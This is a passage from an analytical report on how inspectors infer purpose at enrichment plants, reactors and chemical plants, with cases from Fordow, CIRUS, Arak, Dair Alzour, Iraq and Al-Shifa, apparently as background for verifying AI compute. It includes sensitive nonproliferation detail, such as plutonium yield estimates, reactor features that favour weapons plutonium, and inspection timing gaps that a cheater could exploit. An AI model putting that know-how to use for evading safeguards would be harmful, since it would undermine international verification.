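The compromise works because the most sensitive information is inside each centrifuge, where the casing hides the rotor and other internal parts. Inspectors need information from the pipes and valves, which are outside the casing, and they can check these on a short walk along an agreed route. The operator does not have to open a machine or explain how it works.

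Unannounced inspections partly make up for limited access. If inspectors came on twelve random days a year, they would have about a 64 percent chance of visiting at least once during an undeclared arrangement that lasted 30 days, but only about a 15 percent chance if it lasted five. The operator also must not be able to tell when the year's visits are over.

The project designed this approach for commercial plants of its time. By 1990 safeguards researchers were recommending a fuller study before anyone applied it to much larger plants, which would have more enrichment capacity and more secrets to protect.

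### Fordow, January 2023

Fordow is a smaller Iranian enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom. In November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades there and use them to enrich uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent. Each had 166 IR-6 centrifuges, a newer Iranian model. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that the cascades were running as declared. Iran's safeguards agreement sets no upper limit on enrichment, so the inspectors had to judge the plant against Iran's declaration.

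IAEA inspectors made unannounced visits to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 16 and 21 January 2023. On the second visit, they found that the connections between two cascades differed substantially from the declared design. Iran told them it had made the change on 16 January, after they had left. The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) concluded that Iran had broken its obligation to declare such changes beforehand.

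The visit proved that Iran had made an undeclared change to the plant, but not that it was enriching uranium beyond 60 percent. The agency reported that the cascades were still enriching uranium from 5 percent to as much as 60 percent. The inspectors found the change within five days partly because they had been visiting more often since November. With one random visit a month, they would probably have taken longer to find it.

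On 22 January, during a monthly check, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant's product is sampled. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7 percent uranium-235, so at least a tiny amount of uranium had reached that level, well above anything Iran had declared at Fordow. Inspectors had discovered the new connections only the day before, but the particles did not prove that those connections were responsible.

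Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It suggested this had happened in November 2022, when it started producing 60 percent uranium, or while workers were replacing a feed cylinder. If the particles dated from November, they were older than the undeclared change. A brief overshoot is physically plausible. In Glaser's model of a simpler centrifuge, the product becomes richer when the feed flow drops. But he modeled a single machine enriching natural uranium, so his result cannot show whether two IR-6 cascades would overshoot from 60 to 83.7 percent.

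Inspectors then sampled the cylinder that had collected Fordow's 60 percent product since November. On 26 February they found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent. Two weeks earlier they had verified 19.2 kilograms of this hexafluoride. If one kilogram had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at 60, the average would have been about 61.2 percent. The sample was therefore good evidence that the cylinder did not contain a large amount of more highly enriched uranium. It could not rule out a few grams, or gas that Iran had collected in another container.

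Iran supplied operating data at a series of meetings, and the agency compared the data with its own measurements. On 30 March it told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. This did not confirm that the explanation was true. The agency found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60 percent at Fordow. It said it could confirm that nobody had diverted material only after evaluating the annual inventory check, and it was still doing that evaluation when it reported in May.

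The agency took the episode as clear evidence that it could detect changes at Iranian plants in good time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), an American research group, was more worried, arguing that the agency might still revisit its finding and that Iran had shown it could produce uranium enriched to 90 percent quickly and perhaps secretly. The record supports the agency's claim for a declared plant that inspectors visit every few days. But Iran was able to rearrange two cascades between visits, and the agency had complained in February that undeclared changes undermined its ability to adapt its inspections.

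Both sides then agreed to closer monitoring. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran had accepted a 50 percent increase in inspections at Fordow, and the agency installed instruments there to monitor enrichment levels. Such measures work only while a state allows them. Inspectors had verified Fordow as recently as 28 May 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but lost access later that year.

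Iran's stock of enriched uranium was better evidence of its intentions than the particles were. By February 2023 Iran held an estimated 87.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent in the form of hexafluoride, which could contain about 52 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. The targets it had irradiated in the Tehran research reactor contained only 1.6 kilograms of uranium at that level. A civilian program of that size would not need such a large stock, although Iran may have wanted the option of building a weapon, or something to bargain with, rather than a weapon itself.

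## What a reactor's design and fuel show

Every reactor that runs on uranium produces some plutonium, so producing it is not in itself a sign of a weapons program. Inspectors need to know how much plutonium a reactor makes, how well that plutonium would suit a weapon, and whether the owner can separate it from the fuel. They can learn some of this from the reactor's design and some from fuel that has been in the core.

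### Features that suit a reactor to making plutonium

Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons designers want, forms after uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron. If the fuel stays in the core, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons and makes a weapon harder to design. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 percent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in used fuel from an ordinary power reactor often contains more than 20 percent. A bomb could also be made from power-reactor plutonium, and the IAEA applies the same significant quantity of 8 kilograms to both.

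The time fuel spends in the core is therefore an important clue to a reactor's purpose. Power companies leave fuel in for several years to get as much energy from it as they can. A state that wanted weapon-grade plutonium would take the fuel out much earlier, even though this wastes fuel. Early removal is easier in a reactor that can refuel while running, because the operator does not have to shut it down each time.

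The moderator, which slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions, determines what fuel the reactor can use. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor moderated by it needs enriched uranium. Graphite and heavy water absorb far fewer, so a state can run a reactor moderated by either one on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. Both types have also generated electricity for civilian use. Canada's CANDU power stations use heavy water and natural uranium. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, used graphite and produced electricity for the public and plutonium for bombs.

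Thermal power, the rate at which the core gives off heat, limits how much plutonium a reactor can make. With natural uranium fuel, the yield is very roughly one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A 40-megawatt reactor running at full power for 250 days a year would therefore make about 10 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity. But power alone is a poor guide. Iran's Bushehr power station makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, yet it worries inspectors less than a small research reactor might, because its operator has to shut it down to refuel and Iran has agreed to send the used fuel back to Russia.

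Used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to separate the plutonium by remote control behind thick shielding, in a reprocessing plant. Some countries reprocess fuel for civilian reactors, so such a plant does not prove that a weapons program exists, but it is more suspicious beside a small reactor that generates no electricity.

| Feature | From outside | On a visit | By measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
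| Moderator and fuel | Purchases of graphite or heavy water | Core layout, fresh fuel | Enrichment of the fuel, purity of the graphite |
| Thermal power | Cooling towers, warm water in a river | Pumps and heat exchangers | Flow and temperature of the coolant |
| Refuelling while running | Seldom visible | Refuelling machines, access to the fuel channels | Counts of fuel leaving the core |
| Time in the core | Frequent shutdowns, in a reactor that must stop to refuel | Operating records | Isotopes in the used fuel |
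| Reprocessing | A large, windowless building with a stack | Shielded cells, remote handling equipment | Radioactive gas or plutonium particles |

### Used fuel as evidence of past operation

Irradiation changes fuel permanently. Each fission leaves behind lighter atoms, called fission products, and neutrons turn some of the other atoms into heavier isotopes. Inspectors can check whether the resulting mixture fits the operator's account of how long the fuel was in the core and when it came out.

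Two isotopes of cesium are especially useful because together they help inspectors tell whether fuel left the core earlier than declared or spent less time there. Cesium-137 comes from fission and has a half-life of about 30 years, so the amount in the fuel indicates how much fission took place. Cesium-134 forms mainly when a fission product absorbs a neutron, and its half-life is only about two years. If an operator declares that fuel left the core two years ago when it really came out four years ago, inspectors would find only about half the cesium-134 they expected, but the cesium-137 would be within 5 percent of the expected amount. A shorter irradiation would have reduced the amounts of both isotopes.

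Inspectors can take these readings with a gamma-ray detector, without cutting the fuel open. They can check fuel in a storage pond even more quickly. Used fuel makes the water around it glow faintly blue, so inspectors can look down through a special viewer to see whether an operator has substituted dummies.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear site. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so analysts could estimate when North Korea had last purified the plutonium. The results pointed to several operations over about three years.

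Inspectors wanted to measure selected fuel rods from North Korea's reactor to find out whether the core still held its original fuel. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. Each rod still contained evidence of its own irradiation, but that irradiation depended partly on the rod's position, because neutrons are more plentiful in some parts of a core than in others. Without knowing where each rod had been, inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. Analysts might still learn something from the reactor's graphite, because neutrons alter its trace impurities over the life of the reactor.

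### Following the fuel between visits

At a reactor, inspectors use seals, cameras and counters mainly to make sure that nobody removes fuel unnoticed.

Fuel is fairly simple to track at a power reactor cooled by ordinary water. It sits beneath a heavy lid, which the operator opens every year or two to refuel. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies while the core is open, then put seals where someone would have to break them to reach the fuel again. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the reactor, though a seal cannot prevent it. Cameras above the storage pond take pictures at intervals shorter than the time a crew would need to load fuel into a shielded cask and drive it away. Two used assemblies contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, so even a small error in the count is serious.

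A CANDU reactor is harder to monitor because its operator replaces small fuel bundles almost every day while it runs. Inspectors cannot attend each time, so they install radiation detectors near the core to register bundles as they come out, and counters on the route to the pond. The number of bundles leaving the core should match the number reaching the pond. A significant quantity takes more than a hundred bundles, which gives inspectors more chances to notice a diversion.

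Inspectors have to come back to check seals and service instruments. Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026) reports that by September the IAEA had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, except for an inspection of Bushehr in June. A long gap matters less for used fuel in a sealed core than for a centrifuge cascade that workers can reconnect in days.

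### CIRUS: a peaceful reactor and a peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up in 1960. Indian scientists used it to make isotopes, test materials and train engineers. It ran on natural uranium and could produce 40 megawatts of heat, so it was also well suited to making plutonium.

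India promised Canada that it would use the CIRUS reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The agreement predated the IAEA and gave outside inspectors no right to track the fuel. In the mid-1960s India opened a reprocessing plant at the same site. On 18 May 1974 it tested a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada rejected this claim and suspended nuclear cooperation. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reassess that cooperation if India made an explosive with material from Canadian-supplied reactors.

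Inspectors with the right equipment could have detected fuel leaving the core at Trombay and estimated from its isotopes how long it had been there. The purpose of the reprocessing plant would have been harder to determine, because India also said it wanted plutonium as fuel for a future generation of power reactors. No measurement could have settled whether a nuclear explosion can be peaceful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, avoids that question by forbidding non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear explosives of any kind.

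### Arak: a limit built into the core

Four decades after the Indian test, negotiators were dealing with another 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor, which was nearly complete, at Arak in Iran. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, estimated that the reactor's original design could produce enough weapon-grade plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor with half the thermal power and to fuel it with uranium enriched to 3.67 percent instead of natural uranium. At lower power, the reactor produces fewer neutrons and therefore less plutonium. The enriched fuel contains more uranium-235, so it can supply the same heat from less uranium and stay in the core longer, which turns more of the plutonium-239 into plutonium-240. The rebuilt reactor would still be moderated and cooled by heavy water, according to an annex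 on civil cooperation published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

Iran also had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels and heavy water, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could confirm that nobody would use it again. Iran did so, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. An inspector can check a block of concrete much more easily than a promise to run a reactor in a particular way. Researchers have also proposed hardware limits for AI chips.

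Such limits last only as long as the owner is willing to keep them. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, who then headed Iran's atomic energy organization, said on television that Iran had quietly bought spare tubes like the ones it had filled. The deal's technical annex, also published by the EEAS, requires only that the new reactor make no weapon-grade plutonium "in normal operation". An operator might still take fuel out early or put undeclared uranium in the core, and inspectors would have to watch for both. The deal therefore added other barriers. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran agreed to ship its used fuel abroad and do no reprocessing.

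The redesigned reactor had not started up when Israel bombed the site in June 2025. The redesign is good evidence that engineers can make a reactor much less useful for weapons, but there is no operating record to show how well inspectors could have detected an attempt to get around the limits.

### Dair Alzour: a reactor that never ran

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared the ruins within weeks and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. According to the allegations passed to the IAEA, the building was a reactor that had not yet started up or received any fuel, so inspectors could not expect to find used fuel there and had to work from the design.

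The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how analysts used images to infer the design of a bombed building in Syria. Commercial satellite images gave the building's dimensions, which were similar to those of the 25-megawatt graphite reactor at Yongbyon once the analysts allowed for the part below ground. A photograph supported the allegation that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. Images taken just after the bombing, when the inside was exposed, showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. The agency used these images and photographs of a reactor vessel to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

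The water pipes were probably harder for Syria to explain away. Before the bombing, they ran from the river to the building and back to a point downstream, as they would for cooling a reactor, and the pumps on the river could move enough water to carry away 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometers away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing, when it also removed parts of the return pipe.

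Samples from the site contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite and stainless steel samples were weaker evidence because the specks of graphite were too small to test for the purity a reactor needs, and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses.

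Syria's purchases added circumstantial evidence. Its atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves the radiation shielding of concrete. The agency said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and the agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It acknowledged that absolute proof was impossible and that it had to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information.

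The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 allowed a partial test of that inference. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one of three related sites contained uranium particles, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store. American officials initially described the contents as yellowcake, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Yellowcake is a raw material for many kinds of nuclear fuel, so inspectors would have learned little about the reactor from it.

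*Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The Yongbyon core holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods amounted to roughly one full load for a reactor of that type. Workers digging at Dair Alzour had also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) reports that the inspectors also saw a large store of graphite.

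These discoveries strongly support the 2011 assessment, but the history is still incomplete. The Associated Press reports in *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) that the agency has linked one of the other sites to planned reprocessing, and the Institute for Science and International Security argues that the full extent of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help is still unknown. Murphy reports that the Board nevertheless ended Syria's non-compliance on 9 September (*IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

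Two days earlier, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons but added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). He is right that the agency cannot verify intentions. The design narrowed the plausible uses, but the core had no irradiated fuel to show how Syria had run the reactor, and even a complete fuel record would not have shown why. The best evidence of a weapons purpose is that Syria hid a reactor so well suited to making plutonium, apparently planned to reprocess its fuel, and gave an explanation for the pumps that was inconsistent with the pipes.

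## What equipment and samples show in a chemical plant

Nerve agents and many insecticides belong to the same family of chemicals, and factories can make them in similar equipment. An inspector therefore learns less about purpose from a chemical plant's vessels and pipes than from a reactor's core. Samples can reveal much more, if the inspector knows where they came from and what to test them for.

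### Why the old signs of a weapons plant have weakened

Analysts who suspected a weapons plant used to look for four signs, each for a sound technical reason: corrosion-resistant vessels, unusual containment and ventilation, more waste treatment than the declared product needed, and military protection.

Some chemical warfare agents, or the chemicals used to make them, corrode ordinary steel, so a plant producing these agents needs vessels with a resistant lining or made of a costly alloy. Many companies that make drugs, pesticides or plastics need the same kinds of vessels. Some use them even for mild reactions, because they are easier to reuse for the next product and do not shed metal into the current one.

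To contain toxic chemicals and protect its workers, a weapons plant might keep its process rooms at lower pressure than the corridor outside, so that air leaks inwards, and filter its exhaust. Drug companies now do the same, since some modern medicines can harm the people who make them even in very small amounts. The agenda in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017), from a workshop held in Zagreb that year, includes talks on "highly active" drug ingredients and on custom synthesis, in which a company makes whatever its clients order.

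A large waste treatment unit used to raise suspicion because making warfare agents leaves toxic and corrosive waste. Environmental law now requires many companies to treat such waste themselves, and they often build one unit for a whole site, with room for future products. The unit's size alone is therefore weak evidence of weapons production. An inspector can still compare the waste with what the declared process should produce.

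Fences, guards and blast walls were the easiest signs to see, but BIS points out that ordinary companies have legitimate reasons for them. Anti-aircraft guns are harder to explain commercially, though an army might also use them to defend an explosives factory.

A sign is useful only if it is much more common at weapons plants than at civilian ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of weapons plants have heavy containment. If 1 percent of civilian plants also have it, finding it multiplies the odds that a plant makes weapons by 90. If half of civilian plants have it, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.8. In that case, initial odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise to only about 1 to 556.

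These features still matter when they do not fit the declared product. Heavy containment around a vessel that supposedly makes a detergent ingredient would give an inspector good reason to ask why it is there. Equipment for filling shells with liquid agent would be much stronger evidence of weapons work, but a state can keep it at an army depot far from the plant.

Inspectors have to know how companies currently make chemicals to notice a poor fit. The participants in Zagreb recommended that the OPCW keep up to date with production methods so that it can recognize unusual processes. They also acknowledged that several big changes in the industry over the previous 20 years were recognized only after they had taken shape.

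### Dedicated lines and multipurpose plants

A dedicated line makes one product, often for years. Engineers size each vessel, pump and pipe for a particular process, so an inspector who knows the process can check whether the equipment suits it and estimate how much the line could make. Switching to a very different product usually means rebuilding part of the line, which takes time and is hard to hide from an inspector on site.

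Workers in a multipurpose batch plant load a vessel, run a reaction, empty the vessel and start again. After a run of batches that may last days or months, they clean the equipment and switch to another product. Makers of drugs, pesticides and specialty chemicals work this way because their customers want modest amounts of many products. The operator can connect the same vessels in a different order for each product, so the layout on the day of a visit reveals at most the current product.

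*Advances in Science and Technology* (2014), a reprint of a 2008 article from the journal *Arms Control Today*, says that multipurpose equipment is common in the industry and that manufacturers can "switch production output on short notice". It warns that this creates a risk of standby capabilities, meaning that a plant doing ordinary business could also be ready to make something prohibited.

How quickly a plant can switch products depends on the two products. Staff have to empty and clean the vessels, test for residue, reconnect the pipes, bring in new materials and usually run a trial batch. This probably takes days if the products are similar. It could take weeks or longer if the new product needs better containment or a different kind of waste treatment. Inspectors of Schedule 2 plants have to consider how easily a site could convert, but easy conversion cannot count as evidence of a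 violation, because the owner paid for a plant that could switch products.

### A routine inspection, step by step

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. Most were for plants that make organic chemicals not listed on any of the three schedules. Such a site must be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Thousands of sites are open to inspection, so many go years without a visit.

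Each member state has a national authority that collects companies' declarations and deals with the inspectors. Britain's is part of the energy ministry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors in The Hague check the declaration for inconsistent figures before they travel. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the organization's Scientific Advisory Board proposed digitizing old and new declarations so that software could help find them, with experts reviewing the results.

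Companies with Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals get at least five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. It starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its activities and its safety rules.

Inspectors then tour the plant. At a Schedule 2 site, they can follow the process from the raw materials delivery area, through the vessels and pipes, to the product store and the waste treatment area. They compare the equipment with the company's description and ask about anything that seems to have no purpose, such as a pipe leading to an undeclared tank.

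Inspectors can use the records to check the company's account of the past year. Suppose a company declares that it made 120 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in two-tonne batches, each taking two days in the same vessel. The 60 batches would have occupied the vessel for 120 days. If the company began the year with 40 tonnes in stock and sold 130 tonnes, inspectors should find 30 tonnes in the store. They can also ask how the vessel was used on the other 245 days. A three-week gap might be due to maintenance, a lack of orders or an undeclared product, and purchase orders, waste records and repair logs can help inspectors decide which. At Schedule 3 plants and those with unscheduled chemicals, inspectors see records only if both sides agree that it would help.

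Inspectors may also interview staff, with government representatives present. A shift supervisor who remembers a broken pump can quickly explain a gap in the records. Staff are less likely to volunteer a secret in front of officials, so interviews are probably better for explaining discrepancies than for discovering a hidden program.

Inspectors do not take samples on every visit. When they do, company staff usually draw the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors normally analyze it on site with a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in the sample and breaks their molecules into fragments. Each chemical produces a characteristic pattern of fragments, which the instrument's software compares with an OPCW library. Inspectors can set the software to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so they do not learn the rest of the company's recipe.

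This test works well for chemicals in the library, but a negative result means very little if the chemical has no entry there. Four new entries were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020, after the nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) stated that a lack of information on these chemicals was still hampering verification and asked states to share what they knew. It also called for the OPCW to improve at chemical profiling, in which analysts use features such as impurities to work out how a chemical was made and where it may have come from.

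Before leaving, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the company and the national authority. These findings concern the declaration and any undeclared Schedule 1 chemical. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* gives verification the broader aim of ensuring that scheduled chemicals serve only permitted purposes. A single visit can only partly support that aim, because in a multipurpose plant a clean sample is evidence only about the batch in the vessel and any earlier batches whose residue would have survived the last cleaning.

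### Managed access and the challenge inspection

In a statement to the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy director-general described a strict policy on confidential information as essential because verification is so intrusive. Managed access limits what inspectors see, and the policy covers what they may do with the information they obtain.

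The convention's most detailed rules for managed access are in its part on challenge inspections. The host may lock away papers, cover equipment, and restrict sample analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products are present. It may also limit the number of buildings inspectors can enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. If they could enter 10 buildings out of 50 and one held the evidence, a random selection would have a one in five chance of including it, though in practice they would choose the most suspicious buildings. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with a violation.

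The host may log off its computers and switch off data displays. This hides little from a chemical inspector, because the best evidence is in vessels, drains and drums. A data center inspector could hardly accept the same terms, because the computers are the equipment being inspected.

Any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter. The host could therefore have five days' warning before inspectors enter, although the team can monitor vehicles leaving the site while it waits.

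No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and would like a future AI treaty to use automatic triggers so that no government has to make the accusation. States may also fear the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing, or that the accused state will request an inspection of them in return. The OPCW still trains its staff for challenge inspections, and the threat of one may deter some violations, but the procedure has never been tested against a government determined to cheat.

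Syria shows the harm this reluctance can do. Over 11 years OPCW staff found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, yet no member asked for a challenge inspection. After Assad fell, the new government let OPCW staff visit undeclared sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons, while information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others. By then the visits had identified at least two locations that Syria may have been required to declare.

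### Iraq: pesticides as a cover and as a business

Iraq called its main chemical weapons complex the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The complex, at Muthanna in the desert near Samarra, made mustard gas and nerve agents during the war with Iran in the 1980s. Foreign companies supplied much of the equipment, and some later said they had believed the cover story. The story was technically plausible, because Iraq's farms needed pesticides and a supplier could not tell from an order for corrosion-resistant vessels whether Iraq would use them to make pesticides or weapons.

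UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War had more evidence than the vessels alone. They found munitions, bulk stocks of warfare agents and equipment for filling shells and bombs. Over the following years they supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of agent and more than 400 pieces of production equipment. By then the purpose of Muthanna was no longer in serious doubt, although inspectors argued with Iraq for years about how much it had made.

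Civilian chemical plants were a harder problem because Iraq needed them. Inspectors left many in operation, tagged equipment that could be used for either civilian or weapons production, and installed cameras to check that nobody moved or altered it. This monitoring ended when the inspectors left in December 1998.

Iraq repaired some of the equipment that UN inspectors had destroyed and installed it at a former weapons site in Fallujah, which now had units for making chlorine and phenol. Water companies use chlorine, and manufacturers of plastics and disinfectants use phenol, but both chemicals can also be used in weapons programs. In 2002 the American and British governments cited the rebuilt site as a reason for concern. When UN inspectors visited that December, the chlorine plant was not working. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that Iraq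 had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991.

An analyst who inferred a weapons program from Iraq's chemical equipment would have been right in 1985 and wrong in 2002. The inference was more tempting in 2002 because Iraq had made chemical weapons before and had restored equipment that inspectors had ordered destroyed. These facts were good reasons to look at Fallujah again, but they couldn't establish what the plant was making, which inspectors could find out only by going there.

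### Al-Shifa: a purpose inferred from soil

On 20 August 1998, about two weeks after bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said that a soil sample secretly collected near the factory contained EMPTA, a compound used in making the nerve agent VX. CBS News reported at the time that the officials considered nerve gas the only known purpose of EMPTA.

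The first point in dispute was whether EMPTA had any other use. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a left-wing outlet that opposed the attack, reported that an OPCW spokesman had told a newspaper that EMPTA could have limited commercial uses, such as killing fungus and microbes. The same article described Al-Shifa as Sudan's largest supplier of medicines and veterinary products, with more than half of national output. That gave the factory an obvious reason to exist, though it could still have made a second product in secret.

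The breakdown of EMPTA in soil raised a bigger problem. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), published in *Chemical & Engineering News*, describes tests that the factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned from European laboratories. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it would last. A considerable amount had broken down after one day, and less than 2 percent remained after five. American officials had supposedly collected their sample two months before the attack and analyzed it a month after collecting it. If the breakdown had continued at the rate measured in the laboratory, less than one ten-billionth of the original EMPTA would have been left after 30 days.

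That calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because keeping a sample cold or dry could slow the reaction, and the United States never published how it stored the soil. But EMPTA also breaks down into another compound, EMPA, which should last much longer. Rouhi compares EMPA with a similar breakdown product of sarin, which British scientists found in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. If workers at Al-Shifa had made or spilled much EMPTA, EMPA should still have been there. The laboratories found neither compound in any sample from the ruins.

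The negative result has weaknesses too. The owner paid for the work, and the samples came from a site that missiles had hit. They also came from different spots than the American sample, so both results could be correct if someone had spilled a little EMPTA outside the factory. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Kroll Associates, an investigation firm also working for Idris, found no evidence of secret activity and no more security than at any other chemical plant. The finding about security adds little, because fences and guards reveal little about a plant's purpose.

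Later testimony gave some support to the American view. The New York Review of Books described a court statement by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, as partial but striking corroboration of the claim that the group was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. But that claim doesn't identify a particular factory, and al-Qaeda could have been doing the work elsewhere in the city.

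A reliable soil sample shows what is in the soil, but others also need to know where it came from, who handled it and whether a second laboratory gets the same result. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, it sends samples that need further analysis to at least two independent laboratories. Soon after the attack on Al-Shifa, Amy Smithson, an expert on chemical weapons, told CBS News, "Soil samples don't lie." According to the World Socialist Web Site, American officials refused to let independent analysts examine their evidence on the plant.

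Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1999, so the United States could not have requested a challenge inspection there before the attack. The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998) includes a study of the evidence by Michael Barletta, an American researcher, which Sudan sent to the Secretary-General as an annex. The public evidence that Al-Shifa made chemicals for weapons is weak. Inspectors at the factory before the attack could have sampled its drains and vessels and compared its purchases with its output of medicine, but the missiles destroyed most of that evidence.

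### Smaller, more flexible plants

Even a plant's size may become a less reliable guide to what it can do. In continuous flow chemistry, pumps push ingredients through narrow channels, where they react. The equipment takes up less space than a batch vessel, and operators can move it or rearrange its modules. In its 2023 report, the OPCW board called continuous flow chemistry one of the most promising new technologies in the industry, partly because it makes hazardous reactions safer. That added safety could help people who want to make toxic chemicals, but it could also help inspectors' colleagues, who might bring a mobile unit to a stockpile and destroy warfare agents on the spot.

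According to the board, only specialists could make good flow reactors before 2016. People can now print small ones cheaply, including in plastics that withstand very corrosive chemicals, so a buyer may no longer have to order a conspicuous vessel from one of a few suppliers. The board did not claim that this makes chemical weapons easy to produce. A printer cannot make the agent, and flow systems still have trouble with solids and with switching between very different reactions. A plant would also still have to bring in raw materials and remove product and waste, so inspectors would keep some of their best evidence.

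Automation affects another old indicator, the presence of skilled chemists. By 2023 researchers had built a robotic flow system, with software to help plan the reactions, and used it to make 15 compounds of medical interest. The OPCW working group concluded in March 2026 that less reliance on human expertise and remote access "could alter traditional indicators of chemical weapons-relevant activity". It based this on where the technology was heading rather than on a known case, and noted that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research.

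The group also examined cloud laboratories, where clients send instructions over the internet and machines or staff elsewhere carry out the experiment. An inspector there would find general-purpose equipment that many customers share, and would need the order records to learn who had requested which experiment. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation of the group's findings, lists suspicious queries to AI tools and anomalous synthesis activity among the warning signs that the OPCW should learn to recognize. Both would appear in digital logs, which an inspector can read only if someone has kept them and is willing to hand them over.

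The convention's inspection rules date from when the main concern was large plants with large vessels. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain asked member states to update verification in light of new technology, including at the next review conference in 2028.

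## Why one accelerator cluster can serve many uses

Workers in a multipurpose chemical plant may need days or weeks to switch to another product. To switch an AI cluster to another use, the operator only has to change the software the chips run and the data in their memory.

### One rack through a day

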